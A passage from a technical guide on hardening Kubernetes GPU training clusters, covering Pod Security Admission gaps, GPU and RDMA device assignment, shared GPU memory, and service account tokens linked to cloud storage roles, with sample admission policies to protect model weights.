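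Runtime class exemptions are the most dangerous on a GPU cluster. A runtime class is a named configuration of the container runtime, and a pod selects one through its `runtimeClassName` field. The exemption makes sense for a class that runs pods in a sandbox such as gVisor, because a pod with its own kernel, or a substitute for one, can do less harm with extra privileges. But Alauda's *Pod Security Admission*, documentation from a vendor of Kubernetes platforms, gives a sample configuration that exempts a runtime class called `nvidia`, along with a user called `admin`. A class of that name normally selects NVIDIA's runtime, which adds GPU devices and driver files to an ordinary container that still shares the node's kernel. With this exemption, anyone could write `runtimeClassName: nvidia` in a pod and then set `privileged: true` or mount the node's disk, whatever level the namespace enforces.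 The pod wouldn't even have to request a GPU. (The sample spells the key `runtimeClasses`, whereas Kubernetes uses `runtimeClassNames`, so it may not work as printed.)

GPU pods don't need a runtime class exemption, because neither baseline nor restricted checks `runtimeClassName`. A pod that uses the `nvidia` class and otherwise has ordinary settings passes restricted.

### What restricted leaves unchecked

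If Alice changed her job's `claimName` or `serviceAccountName`, the job could reach other weights and would still pass the restricted level. That level checks that a volume is a persistent volume claim or a Secret, but not which claim or Secret it is, and it has no rule on service accounts.

This is by design. The proposal for Pod Security Admission aims to stop pods from taking over their nodes, and lists attacks beyond that boundary, including those on Secrets, as outside its goals. It also excludes fields for which no single rule would suit every cluster, such as the image, the runtime class and resource requests. The right claim for Alice's job depends on her project, so a level that is the same everywhere can't include it.

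The Restricted level rejects user ID 0 but accepts every other user ID and every group ID. Kubernetes' *Mapping PodSecurityPolicies to Pod Security Standards* marks `runAsGroup`, `fsGroup` and supplemental groups as "No opinion", so every level accepts any value for them. Alice can therefore add another team's group to her pod. She can also choose any SELinux level, the label that separates one container from another on nodes that use SELinux.

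User namespaces weaken the check on user IDs further, because Kubernetes stops checking `runAsNonRoot` and `runAsUser` when a pod sets `hostUsers: false`, even in a restricted namespace. Root in such a pod is never a privileged user on the node, so the documentation says this raises no security concern. But user namespaces don't change the IDs that apply to volumes, so a job in a restricted namespace can set `hostUsers: false` and `runAsUser: 0` and open files owned by root on any volume it mounts. It can't ignore the permissions on other users' files, because the restricted level still makes it drop DAC_OVERRIDE, but many training images run as root, so root may well own a large share of the checkpoints. A cluster's own rule on `runAsUser` therefore has to refuse 0 as well.

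The levels also don't limit how many GPUs or RDMA devices a pod may request. Network policies are separate objects that select pods by their labels, and Pod Security Admission doesn't check whether a policy exists or which labels a pod has. It doesn't check the fields that choose a node either, so a submitter can direct a pod to the machine that holds another team's cache. This is harmless while the pod's processes stay inside their containers, but it would help an attacker who could escape.

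The controller doesn't check commands that users run in existing pods through `kubectl exec`. Anyone allowed to use `kubectl exec` in `team-a` can open a shell in Alice's running job and read `/base`, and only authorization can prevent this.

### The privileges that GPU and RDMA work requests

A pod that adds the IPC_LOCK capability fails baseline, and the only less restrictive level is privileged. A namespace set to privileged to admit that pod also accepts privileged containers and `hostPath` mounts from everyone who can submit jobs to it. The Kubernetes project has considered adding a level in between but has not done so, explaining that privileges above baseline are usually specific to one application, so administrators should define a policy case by case. It may reconsider if a clear need appears.

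Training clusters do have a few recurring needs, and several of them no longer require any exemption.

RDMA works only on pinned memory, which the kernel keeps in place. Red Hat's *Increasing the amount of memory that users are allowed to pin* explains that pinning is a privileged operation because a user who pins too much can exhaust the machine's memory. Sample jobs therefore often add capabilities. A baseline namespace would refuse one from Alibaba Cloud, which requests eight GPUs and one RDMA device, because it adds IPC_LOCK and SYS_RESOURCE, the latter of which lets a process raise its own resource limits.

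The kernel requires the IPC_LOCK capability only when a process exceeds its locked-memory limit. NVIDIA's *RDMA / InfiniBand on AKS*, a guide for Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service, removes that limit for the container runtime and the kubelet on each GPU node. Pods inherit the setting and, according to the guide, then don't need IPC_LOCK. SYS_RESOURCE should also be unnecessary if a job adds it only to raise the same limit. Any pod on those nodes can then lock as much memory as its own memory limit allows, which could disrupt neighbouring pods but doesn't expose their weights.

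Of these two solutions, only raising the node's limit works for jobs that run as an ordinary user. Their processes don't start with an added capability, and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops them from gaining it later. If Alice added IPC_LOCK to her hardened job, large RDMA transfers would probably still fail.

Some jobs set `hostNetwork: true` to reach a fast network card directly, but they don't need to on clusters with a device plugin for RDMA. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in GPUs, tells users in its September 2026 guide to request a resource called `rdma/ib` and set some environment variables. Ordinary control traffic uses the pod's own network interface. OKD, the community edition of OpenShift, describes three ways to give pods RDMA: several pods can share one device, a plugin can move a network device from the node into a pod, or the hardware can split one card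 into several virtual ones. All three work over Ethernet and over InfiniBand, a network built for clusters. A pod that gets RDMA in any of these ways can leave `hostNetwork` unset and pass either the Baseline or the Restricted level.

Pods still need host networking if the cluster has no such plugin or the network vendor's software depends on the node's interfaces. These pods should at least drop all capabilities, so they can't record other pods' packets or change the node's firewall. Few users should be able to submit jobs to their namespace, since Pod Security Admission can't allow `hostNetwork` without also lifting its other restrictions.

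Profilers measure where a program spends its time, and most training jobs don't need extra privileges to use them. PyTorch's own profiler runs inside the training process. Sampling tools often need SYS_PTRACE to attach to a process that is already running, but usually not if they start the training script themselves, because Linux generally lets a process inspect its own descendants. Since version 5.8, Linux has had a separate PERFMON capability for kernel-level measurements. It is much narrower than SYS_ADMIN, but Baseline still doesn't allow it.

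NVIDIA's driver normally limits GPU hardware counters to administrators, and a common workaround is to give the container SYS_ADMIN. The driver also has a setting that opens the counters to ordinary users. A cluster can enable it on a few nodes kept for profiling, and jobs there can use a small test model instead of the real checkpoint. This is less convenient, but few profiling questions depend on the actual weight values.

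Driver and monitoring pods do need strong privileges. NVIDIA's guide labels the namespace of its network operator `privileged`, and its device plugin runs privileged on the node's network with the node's `/dev` directory mounted. The pod that raises the memory limit is privileged and uses `hostPID`. Monitoring agents that report disk and processor use often mount parts of the node's file system too. These pods' needs don't justify exempting training jobs. The privileged label belongs on a namespace where only administrators can create pods, and training namespaces can stay at baseline or restricted.

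NVIDIA's guide also installs the device plugin and the memory-limit pod in `kube-system` without labelling that namespace. This works if unlabelled namespaces default to privileged. An administrator who sets a stricter default has to label or exempt `kube-system` first.

A provider can remove the need for some of these pods by building the drivers into the node. CoreWeave preinstalls the kernel drivers and warns customers not to add other driver tools. This leaves customers with fewer privileged pods to protect, but they depend on the provider's software, which they can't inspect through admission rules.

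### Rules between baseline and privileged

OpenShift kept the approach that Kubernetes abandoned. Its security context constraints are objects that list permitted values for each field, and administrators grant them to users, groups or service accounts. According to OKD's documentation, when a pod request arrives, the admission controller collects the constraints available to the requesting user and to the pod's service account. It sorts them by priority, then from most to least restrictive. It fills in values that the pod left out and accepts the pod under the first constraint whose rules the pod satisfies. If none fits, it refuses the pod.

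Several of the default constraints fall between the Kubernetes levels in strictness. `hostnetwork-v2` permits host networking but drops all capabilities and requires a seccomp profile. An administrator could grant it to one service account for jobs that need the node's network, while every other job in the same namespace runs under `restricted-v2`. On Kubernetes without such constraints, that namespace would need the privileged label.

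The constraints also cover user IDs. Each namespace has an assigned range, and under `restricted-v2` a pod may use only IDs from that range. A submitter in `team-a` can't use the ID of someone in another team, but Pod Security Admission would allow it.

The `restricted-v2` constraint, like the older `restricted`, allows any supplemental group, so a pod can join another team's group and read files that the group may read. Adding a stricter constraint doesn't help, because the controller accepts a pod if any available constraint fits, and every authenticated user has `restricted-v2`. Red Hat's *Managing security context constraints* warns that editing the default constraint can cause problems for platform pods and during upgrades, so a separate admission rule on `supplementalGroups` is safer.

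Granting privileges to service accounts also has the same weakness as PodSecurityPolicy. When a user submits a Job, OpenShift considers only the service account that the Job's pods use. If an account in `team-a` can use the `hostnetwork-v2` security context constraint, anyone who can create pods there can name that account and use the node's network. The privileged account therefore needs its own namespace with few submitters, or a rule limiting who may name it. Reviewers should also check for the `openshift.io/run-level` label, which turns off all security context constraints in a namespace.

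On other Kubernetes clusters, administrators can fill the gap with custom policies. Sable mentioned Kyverno and OPA/Gatekeeper as alternatives when PodSecurityPolicy was being phased out, and Kubernetes now has its own ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which needs no separate service. These policies can match a namespace, service account or label, and can permit one capability for one kind of job. They can also check the claim names, user IDs and service accounts that the published levels don't check.

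Custom rules can add restrictions to a level but can't relax it, because a refusal by any admission controller ends the request. To let one job use host networking, an administrator has to set the namespace to `enforce: privileged` and write a policy that repeats every baseline check except that one. If the policy misses another check, pods can set that field freely. Kyverno reduces this risk with a rule type that applies a published level minus listed exceptions. The namespace should still keep the label `audit: baseline`. The API server then records every pod that violates baseline in the audit log, where an administrator can see whether any used more than the permitted exception.

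## GPU and RDMA devices: how a container gets them and what admission can see

Alice's fine-tuning job requests its GPUs in one line, `nvidia.com/gpu: 8`. An admission rule can check that number, but not which eight GPUs the job will get, which of the node's files will come with them, or whether another job uses the same hardware, because programs on the node decide these things after the API server accepts the pod. Other fields can give a container a GPU without that line.

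### From the resource limit to the GPU

According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, a device plugin connects to the kubelet through a socket on the node, registers a resource name such as `nvidia.com/gpu` and sends a list of the devices it manages. The kubelet reports the total to the API server, and the scheduler places Alice's pod on a node with eight GPUs free.

Before the container starts, the kubelet calls the plugin's `Allocate` function. The plugin can reply with device files, mounts, environment variables and annotations, which the kubelet passes to the container runtime. None of this goes through admission control, so a plugin can mount a directory from the node into a container whose specification has no `hostPath` volume. Administrators therefore have to trust the plugin as much as the kubelet. They also have to protect `/var/lib/kubelet/device-plugins`, which holds the sockets,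 because a job that could write there could register its own plugin.

A GPU container needs device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`, which programs open to reach the hardware, and driver libraries that match the node's kernel driver. Building the libraries into the image would tie the image to one driver version, so NVIDIA's container toolkit adds the node's copies when the container starts. In the older method, the plugin puts the list of assigned GPUs in an environment variable, `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`. While the container is starting, NVIDIA's runtime runs a program on the node, called a hook, that reads the variable and adds the matching files.

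The Container Device Interface (CDI) replaces the variable with a named entry, in a file on the node, that lists everything a container needs to use one device. The plugin returns the entry's name, and the ordinary runtime, containerd or CRI-O, makes the changes to the container. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* says that CDI has been the default since version 25.10 of the GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA's drivers, plugin and toolkit. NVIDIA's CDI entries still include hooks, so flaws in the toolkit's hooks remain a concern.

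One of these hooks fails in a pod with `hostUsers: false`, which is among the hardened settings for Alice's job. The hook runs as an unprivileged user of the node and can't read the container's configuration file, so the container doesn't start. NVIDIA doesn't support user namespaces for GPU pods and tells users to omit the field. On a cluster that uses the GPU Operator, Alice has to remove `hostUsers: false`, and an admission rule that requires this setting has to exempt GPU pods.

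### Dynamic resource allocation

A count can't describe a particular kind of GPU or how to share one. Dynamic resource allocation (DRA), stable since Kubernetes 1.35, lets a submitter describe the device in a separate object. In the scheme that Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* sets out, a driver publishes the devices on each node along with attributes such as model and memory size. An administrator or the driver defines device classes, which are categories of device that users may request. A submitter then writes a ResourceClaim, which requests devices from a class, or a ResourceClaimTemplate, from which Kubernetes makes a separate claim for each pod:

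```yaml
apiVersion: resource.k8s.io/v1
kind: ResourceClaimTemplate
metadata: {name: eight-gpus, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  spec:
    devices:
      requests:
      - name: gpus
        exactly: {deviceClassName: gpu.nvidia.com, count: 8}
```

The scheduler chooses the devices and records them in the claim's status. The driver prepares them on the node, and the runtime adds them to the container through CDI.

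The pod contains only the name of the claim or template, so a rule that reads pods can't tell how many devices the job requests or from which class. Administrators need a second rule that checks claims and templates when someone creates them. Neither object's specification can change afterwards, so one check is enough.

Pods that name the same ResourceClaim share its devices. The claim must be in the pods' own namespace, but anyone who submits jobs there can name it. A training namespace should therefore accept pods that use a ResourceClaimTemplate and refuse pods that name an existing claim, unless a team has a reason to share.

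A request with `adminAccess: true` gives access to devices that other jobs are using, for monitoring and repair. The driver may add further permissions. The API server accepts the field only in namespaces with the label `resource.kubernetes.io/admin-access: "true"`. Like Pod Security Admission, the design proposal, *KEP-5018*, assumes that ordinary users can't label namespaces. The label covers every type of device, so users in a namespace labeled for network monitoring can also request administrative access to GPUs.

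Kubernetes' *Good practices for Dynamic Resource Allocation as a Cluster Admin* recommends that only administrators and drivers have access to device classes and device lists. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has required separate permissions to update a claim's status, where the scheduler records its choice of device.

A cluster can adopt DRA without any change to Alice's job. A feature that became stable in Kubernetes 1.37 lets a DRA driver serve requests such as `nvidia.com/gpu: 8`. It also accepts resource names made of `deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/` followed by the name of any device class. A rule that limits only `nvidia.com/gpu` would miss these, so rules should list the permitted resource names and refuse the rest.

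### Ways to get a GPU without requesting one

On nodes that use the older hook, the runtime can't distinguish between the possible sources of `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`. The plugin sets it for containers that requested GPUs, but a submitter can also set it in the specification, and an image can contain it. NVIDIA's CUDA base images set it to `all`. If NVIDIA's runtime is the node's default, as an older NVIDIA installation guide configures it, a container from such an image may see all the node's GPUs without requesting any. Kubernetes doesn't track this use and can assign the same GPUs to someone else.

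The toolkit's configuration file has a setting for this, `accept-nvidia-visible-devices-envvar-when-unprivileged`, which should be false. The plugin then needs another way to pass its list of devices. NVIDIA's *k8s device plugin* describes an option that passes them as volume mounts, which the toolkit accepts if `accept-nvidia-visible-devices-as-volume-mounts` is true. If an administrator changes only the first setting, GPU jobs start without GPUs. Bottlerocket's *nvidia-container-runtime*, part of the documentation for a Linux distribution built to run containers, lists the safe values of both settings as the defaults.

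With CDI enabled in the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's runtime doesn't start ordinary pods, so `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` has no effect on them. A pod can still select that runtime with `runtimeClassName: nvidia`, which no Pod Security level forbids. NVIDIA recommends that only management containers, such as monitoring agents, use the variable. Jobs that request GPUs in the normal way don't need the runtime class on these clusters, so an admission policy can reject it in training namespaces.

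The GPU Operator also has an optional plugin for the Node Resource Interface (NRI), which lets extensions change containers as they start. Turning it on removes the `nvidia` runtime class, but according to NVIDIA's current documentation, a pod in any namespace can then request a particular GPU without a resource limit by putting the GPU's identifier in an annotation. These identifiers aren't secret, since every job can read those of its own GPUs. Requests for all GPUs on the node work only from the operator's namespace and any others that an administrator lists. NVIDIA documents this namespace limit for the annotation but doesn't mention one for the environment variable, so a cluster that enables the plugin should test both.

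The toolkit setting applies only to unprivileged containers, so it doesn't stop a privileged pod from accessing the node's other GPUs. containerd can keep those GPUs' device files out of the pod if `privileged_without_host_devices` is true, but the pod can still reach the node in other ways.

An unprivileged container that mounts `/dev` through `hostPath` sees all the device files, but the kernel lets it open only the devices on a list that the runtime provides. The mount also exposes `/dev/shm`, including any data that pods with `hostIPC` keep there.

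| Route | Setting on the node | Admission rule |
|---|---|---|
| `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` | Ignore it in unprivileged containers | Refuse it, except with the value `void` |
| `runtimeClassName: nvidia` | The same toolkit setting | Refuse the class in training namespaces |
| NVIDIA's NRI annotation | Leave the NRI plugin off | Refuse annotations that begin with `nvidia.cdi.k8s.io/` |
| `privileged: true` | `privileged_without_host_devices`, as a second barrier | Baseline level |
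| `hostPath` mount of `/dev` | The runtime's device list, on by default | Baseline level |
| `adminAccess: true` | None | Built-in namespace check; restrict who can label namespaces |

Admission rules can't read the environment variables set in an image, but they can add `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=void` to every container that requests no GPU. NVIDIA's runtime treats this value as a request for no GPUs, and a value in the specification overrides the one in the image. Containers that request GPUs must not receive it, because it could also override the device plugin's GPU list.

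### RDMA devices

A container uses RDMA through device files in `/dev/infiniband`, which a device plugin assigns much as GPUs are assigned. The administrator chooses the resource name, which is `example.com/rdma` in Alice's job. The meaning of a request for one device depends on the plugin. A shared plugin advertises one network adapter many times, perhaps as a hundred devices, and gives every container the same files. A request therefore gives permission to use the adapter, and the number requested doesn't correspond to a share of it. An exclusive plugin gives each pod its own adapter or its own virtual function, which is a virtual card split from an adapter.

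This difference matters because a program that uses RDMA registers a region of memory, which on many training clusters can be GPU memory, and gives its peers a key that lets them read it. The key is only a 32-bit number, so the separation between jobs also depends on which adapters can reach each other. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) includes poorly separated RDMA regions among the ways a neighbour could reach model weights. With virtual functions, a network administrator can put each team's pods in a separate network partition, but pods that share one adapter are harder to separate.

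A virtual function often comes with a second network interface, which a pod requests in the annotation `k8s.v1.cni.cncf.io/networks`. Multus, a program that attaches extra networks to pods, reads the annotation and looks up the network definition it names. No Pod Security level checks this annotation, and Kubernetes network policies usually don't cover the extra interface. The annotation can hold a comma-separated list or JSON, and it can name a definition in another namespace unless the administrator has turned on Multus's namespace isolation. A rule that searches the text for forbidden names is therefore easy to get wrong, and an admission check should instead compare the whole value with an approved one.

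Submitters may also get RDMA devices through the GPU software. Chainguard's *Image Overview* for its packaged copy of NVIDIA's device plugin lists an option that starts GPU containers with `NVIDIA_MOFED=enabled`, which makes NVIDIA's runtime add the node's NVIDIA network adapters. The option is off by default, but a submitter can set the variable wherever NVIDIA's runtime starts the container, so a rule on `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` should also cover `NVIDIA_MOFED`.

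DRA could replace both the count and the annotation. A driver can offer network adapters as a device class, and a claim can ask for a GPU and an adapter that are close together on the node. The driver can also report the adapter's interface name and addresses in the claim's status, in a field that has been stable since Kubernetes 1.37, so an administrator may be able to look up which pod has which address. Kubernetes cautions that the field's accuracy depends on the driver.

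If NVLink, NVIDIA's interconnect, links GPUs across nodes, jobs can share GPU memory between machines without an RDMA adapter. The Kubernetes driver for NVIDIA GPUs manages this through a custom resource called a ComputeDomain. When a user creates one, a controller starts a helper pod on each node. The job's pods then claim a channel, which the driver adds to their containers as a device file. Admission rules therefore need to check claims for channels as well as for GPUs.

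Admission control can't check the node's limit on locked memory because no field in the pod specification sets it. Where administrators have raised that limit, a rule can refuse the IPC_LOCK capability in every training namespace.

### What another job on the same GPU can read

Model weights are unencrypted while a GPU uses them. Jain and colleagues note that even confidential computing, a hardware mode that encrypts transfers between the processor and the GPU, only controls access to GPU memory and doesn't encrypt the memory's contents. The GPU driver separates jobs by giving each process its own address space, and in some modes the hardware also separates them.

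When each job has whole GPUs, no other container should be able to open the devices that hold its weights. If a job opens another job's GPU through one of the routes above, it can run programs there and use up memory, but it can't read the other job's weights with ordinary driver calls. To read them, it would need a flaw in the driver or control of the node.

Time-slicing deliberately removes the separation between devices. The administrator configures the plugin to advertise one GPU as four, for example, and the containers take turns on it. The hardware doesn't divide the memory between them, and a serious fault in one program can stop the others. A specification with `nvidia.com/gpu: 1` looks the same whether or not the GPU is shared, unless the administrator has the plugin advertise shared GPUs as `nvidia.com/gpu.shared`. Multi-Process Service, another of NVIDIA's sharing modes, lets programs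 run at the same time instead of in turn, and it protects model weights no better. Jobs from teams that aren't allowed to see each other's models shouldn't share a GPU in either mode.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. Under one of the plugin's settings, each size of partition has its own resource name, such as `nvidia.com/mig-1g.10gb`, which an admission rule can check. A program in one partition can't address the memory of another. The partitions still share a driver and some hardware, and *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that on one NVIDIA chip this sharing leaked which kind of workload a neighbour was running, though not the contents of its memory. MIG is a reasonable choice for small jobs but of little use to a job that needs 32 GPUs.

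Weights may also remain in GPU memory after a job ends. Alice's 140-gigabyte model, split evenly over 32 GPUs, would leave about 4.4 gigabytes on each. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee that anything clears this memory. A device plugin can clean a GPU during allocation or reset it before a container starts, but both steps are optional. As of version 0.14, NVIDIA listed GPU cleanup among the features its plugin lacked.

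The protection comes mainly from NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, which contains code that clears memory when a process frees it, so a new job normally finds no old data. The job specification has no field to request this, and no admission rule can confirm it. An administrator who doesn't want to rely on it can reset the GPUs or reboot the node before another team uses it. With DRA, a driver can clean devices after a job, but the Kubernetes documentation warns that the cleanup can't finish if someone removes the driver from the node first. The administrator can also create a DeviceTaintRule, stable since Kubernetes 1.37, to keep new pods off a device until someone has reset it.

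### Device fields and rules for the example job

Alice's job needs only its two resource limits, and an annotation if RDMA uses a second network:

```yaml
template:
  metadata:
    annotations:
      k8s.v1.cni.cncf.io/networks: training-rdma   # only for a second network
  spec:
    containers:
    - name: trainer
      resources:
        limits:
          nvidia.com/gpu: 8
          example.com/rdma: 1
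```

The following ValidatingAdmissionPolicy checks these fields and rejects the alternatives. It applies to pods, including those that controllers create, and to debugging containers that users add later. It assumes that GPU pods work without a runtime class, as they do with CDI in the GPU Operator.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-devices
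spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: ctrs
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers
      + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
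      + object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
  - name: notes
    expression: "object.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  validations:
  - message: "This resource name is not on the approved list."
    expression: >-
      variables.ctrs.all(c, c.?resources.?limits.orValue({}).all(r,
      r in ['cpu', 'memory', 'ephemeral-storage',
      'nvidia.com/gpu', 'example.com/rdma']))
  - message: "Training pods may not set a runtime class or device claims."
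    expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) && !has(object.spec.resourceClaims)
  - message: "Training pods may not choose devices through variables."
    expression: >-
      variables.ctrs.all(c, c.?env.orValue([]).all(e,
      !(e.name in ['NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES', 'NVIDIA_MOFED'])
      || e.?value.orValue('') == 'void'))
  - message: "This device or network annotation is not allowed."
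    expression: >-
      variables.notes.all(k, !k.startsWith('nvidia.cdi.k8s.io/'))
      && variables.notes[?'k8s.v1.cni.cncf.io/networks']
      .orValue('training-rdma') == 'training-rdma'
```

The policy has no effect until an administrator adds a binding, which selects the namespaces it covers. The binding should exclude namespaces for device plugins and monitoring agents. The policy rejects all explicit claims, so a cluster where submitters write their own needs rules on the claims and templates in place of that line. The check on environment variables misses those that an image sets or that a container loads from a ConfigMap through `envFrom`, so the node's setting is still necessary.

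Administrators can check the actual assignment only on the node. A local kubelet service lists the devices assigned to each container, including, in current releases, those from DRA claims. A monitoring agent can compare this list with the processes running on each GPU and report any process whose container wasn't assigned that GPU. The agent needs privileged access to the node, so it belongs in the device plugin's namespace.

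## Service accounts, tokens and cloud roles: whose permissions a job runs with

Alice's job contains the line `serviceAccountName: finetune`. This line determines what her pods may do through the Kubernetes API and, on a cloud cluster, which storage buckets they may read, but no Pod Security level checks it. Once the pods start, they run with the permissions of `finetune`, or of any other account in `team-a` that she names there, instead of Alice's own.

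### Who can use a service account

Each namespace has a service account called `default`, which Kubernetes assigns to pods that don't name another. Administrators create more accounts and give them permissions, usually through role-based access control (RBAC). In RBAC, a role lists permitted actions, and a binding grants the role to a user or a service account.

A binding controls what an account may do, but not who may run pods under it. Kubernetes has no built-in check that the submitter is allowed to use the account. If `team-a` also has an account called `evaluator` that can read every model, anyone who can create pods there can run one as `evaluator` and read every model too.

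Bindings in other namespaces can also grant a service account permissions. In an example from Kubernetes, a binding stored in the `maintenance` namespace lets an account in the `dev` namespace list Jobs in `maintenance`. An administrator who reviews only the bindings in `team-a` would miss a grant like this.

According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, nobody can change the service account of an existing pod, so a rule on `serviceAccountName` only has to run at pod creation. The field has a deprecated alias, `serviceAccount`. The API server copies the alias into `serviceAccountName` for pods and built-in types such as Job, but not inside custom resources, so a rule that reads the pod template in a RayCluster has to check both names.

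### The token that Kubernetes mounts

By default, Kubernetes mounts a token for the pod's service account in every container, under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`. The token is signed text that lists the account, the pod, an expiry time and an audience (the service that should accept it). When a program presents the token, the API server checks the signature, the expiry time, the audience and whether the pod still exists. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-1205* tied tokens to an expiry time and an object. Older tokens, which Kubernetes kept in Secrets, never expired.

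The mounted token can last much longer than the one hour that *Identity and Access Management*, AWS's security guide for its managed Kubernetes service, EKS, gives as the default. The sample token that Kubernetes publishes expires one year after its issue, and a separate field marks the end of the first hour. The API server extends mounted tokens so that older programs, which read the file only once, keep working. An administrator can turn the extension off with `--service-account-extend-token-expiration=false`. In either case, the API server rejects the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time. With the extension on, a copied token works for as long as the job runs, which can be weeks for a training job.

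Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the account or the pod stops the automatic mount. If the two disagree, the pod's value applies, so Alice can turn mounting back on for her pod even if an administrator has turned it off for every account in `team-a`. Her pod can also request a token through a projected volume when automatic mounting is off, and she chooses that token's audience and lifetime. The restricted level permits projected volumes and doesn't check the token's audience.

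### What a training job can do with the token

Alice's training script never calls the Kubernetes API, so the token is useful only to someone who misuses the job. In a new namespace the token gives little access, because the `default` account can only look up which API types the cluster offers. Problems usually start when someone binds a role to `default` to get one tool working, because every pod in the namespace that doesn't name an account then gets that role too.

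A few permissions lead from a token to model weights:

| Permission of the account | What a job running as that account can do |
|---|---|
| `get`, `list` or `watch` on Secrets | Read storage keys; `list` and `watch` return the contents too |
| `create` on pods or Jobs | Start a pod with another account or claim in the namespace |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Get a token for another account without starting a pod |
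| `create` on `pods/exec` | Run commands in another job's container and read what it mounts |

Admission rules still check any pods that such a job creates, but not what it reads. Some training tools do need API access, such as a Ray head pod that adds and removes workers as the load changes. Those pods should have their own account, separate from the one that can read checkpoints.

### How a service account becomes a cloud role

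Each cloud provider controls access to object storage through its own identity and access management (IAM) system, not through Kubernetes permissions. An administrator links a service account to an identity in that system. The pod then exchanges a Kubernetes token for temporary cloud credentials, so the cluster doesn't have to store long-lived access keys.

The older method on AWS is IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA). The administrator writes the name of an AWS role in an annotation on the service account. When a pod with that account is created, the API server calls a service known as a webhook during admission. The webhook adds a second token to the pod, along with two environment variables that give the token's path and the role. The AWS library in the container sends the token to AWS, which returns credentials if the role's trust policy accepts the account.

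AWS checks the token's signature but doesn't ask the API server whether the pod still exists. According to the Kubernetes documentation, services that validate tokens this way keep accepting them until they expire, and the sample IRSA token in the AWS guide lasts 24 hours. If an administrator deletes a suspicious job, its API token stops working soon afterwards, but a copy of its AWS token may work for the rest of the day, so the administrator also has to block the role in AWS.

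The newer method, EKS Pod Identity, stores the link between service account and role in AWS, so Kubernetes users have no annotation to edit. An administrator associates a role with a service account in a particular cluster and namespace, and needs AWS permission to assign that role. The cluster gives the pod a token and the address of an agent on the node, and the agent fetches the credentials, according to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*. AWS recommends this method unless a cluster has a specific need for IRSA.

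Pod Identity also tags the credentials with the names of the cluster, namespace, service account and pod, and a storage policy can test these tags. AWS suggests using them to let many service accounts share one role. The policy should then test the cluster and namespace as well as the service account, because another cluster can have a service account with the same name. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes an alternative, in which each association has its own short policy and the pod gets only the permissions that both the role and that policy allow. An association can't use tags and a session policy together.

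On Google Cloud, the administrator can name a pod's Kubernetes service account directly in a bucket's access policy. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains that a metadata server on each node of GKE, the company's managed Kubernetes service, intercepts the pod's request for credentials and exchanges a Kubernetes token for them. In an older method, the Kubernetes service account acts as a separate Google service account, which requires both a policy in Google Cloud and an annotation in the cluster.

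On Azure, the administrator annotates the service account with the ID of a managed identity, Azure's counterpart of a role, and registers the account on that identity. The pod must also have the label `azure.workload.identity/use: "true"`. A webhook then adds a token to the pod, and the Azure library exchanges it for an access token. The submitter controls the label, but the label gives the pod only the identity of its service account.

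| Method | Where the link is | Audience of the added token |
|---|---|---|
| AWS IRSA | Annotation on the account, and the role's trust policy | `sts.amazonaws.com` |
| AWS Pod Identity | Association in AWS | `pods.eks.amazonaws.com` |
| Google Cloud | Access policy that names the account | None added to the pod |
| Azure | Annotation on the account, and a record on the managed identity | `api://AzureADTokenExchange` |

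### From one string to one storage prefix

Suppose Alice's job downloads its base checkpoint from an S3 bucket, Amazon's object storage, instead of mounting a claim. With IRSA, the administrator first links the account to a role:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: finetune
  namespace: team-a
  annotations:
    eks.amazonaws.com/role-arn: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/team-a-finetune
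```

The role needs a trust policy, which says who may use it, and a permission policy, which says what it may do. The important parts are these, with `ISSUER` in place of the cluster's own address:

```text
Trust policy, condition:
  "StringEquals": {
    "ISSUER:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "ISSUER:sub": "system:serviceaccount:team-a:finetune"
  }

Permission policy, statement:
  "Effect": "Allow",
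  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/base-70b/*"
```

When the Job controller creates a pod, the webhook looks up `finetune`, finds the annotation and adds the token. When the training script requests a file, the AWS library sends the token to AWS, which compares the token's subject with the `sub` line and returns credentials for `team-a-finetune`. S3 then lets the script download only the files in the bucket whose names begin with `base-70b/`.

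The last line of the permission policy is easy to get wrong. The sample in AWS's *Assign IAM roles to Kubernetes service accounts* names only the bucket, which doesn't match any file in it. An administrator whose downloads fail may add `/*` after the bucket's name, which lets the account read every model in the bucket. Google Cloud's worked example also grants read access to a whole bucket. A condition on the file's name can limit that grant to files with a given prefix, and Azure has similar conditions.

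If Alice changes her job's service account from `finetune` to `evaluator`, and the evaluation role covers `example-models/*`, the job can download all the team's models. Its image, command and mounts stay the same. AWS allows the download because the token belongs to `evaluator`.

### Falling back to the node's role

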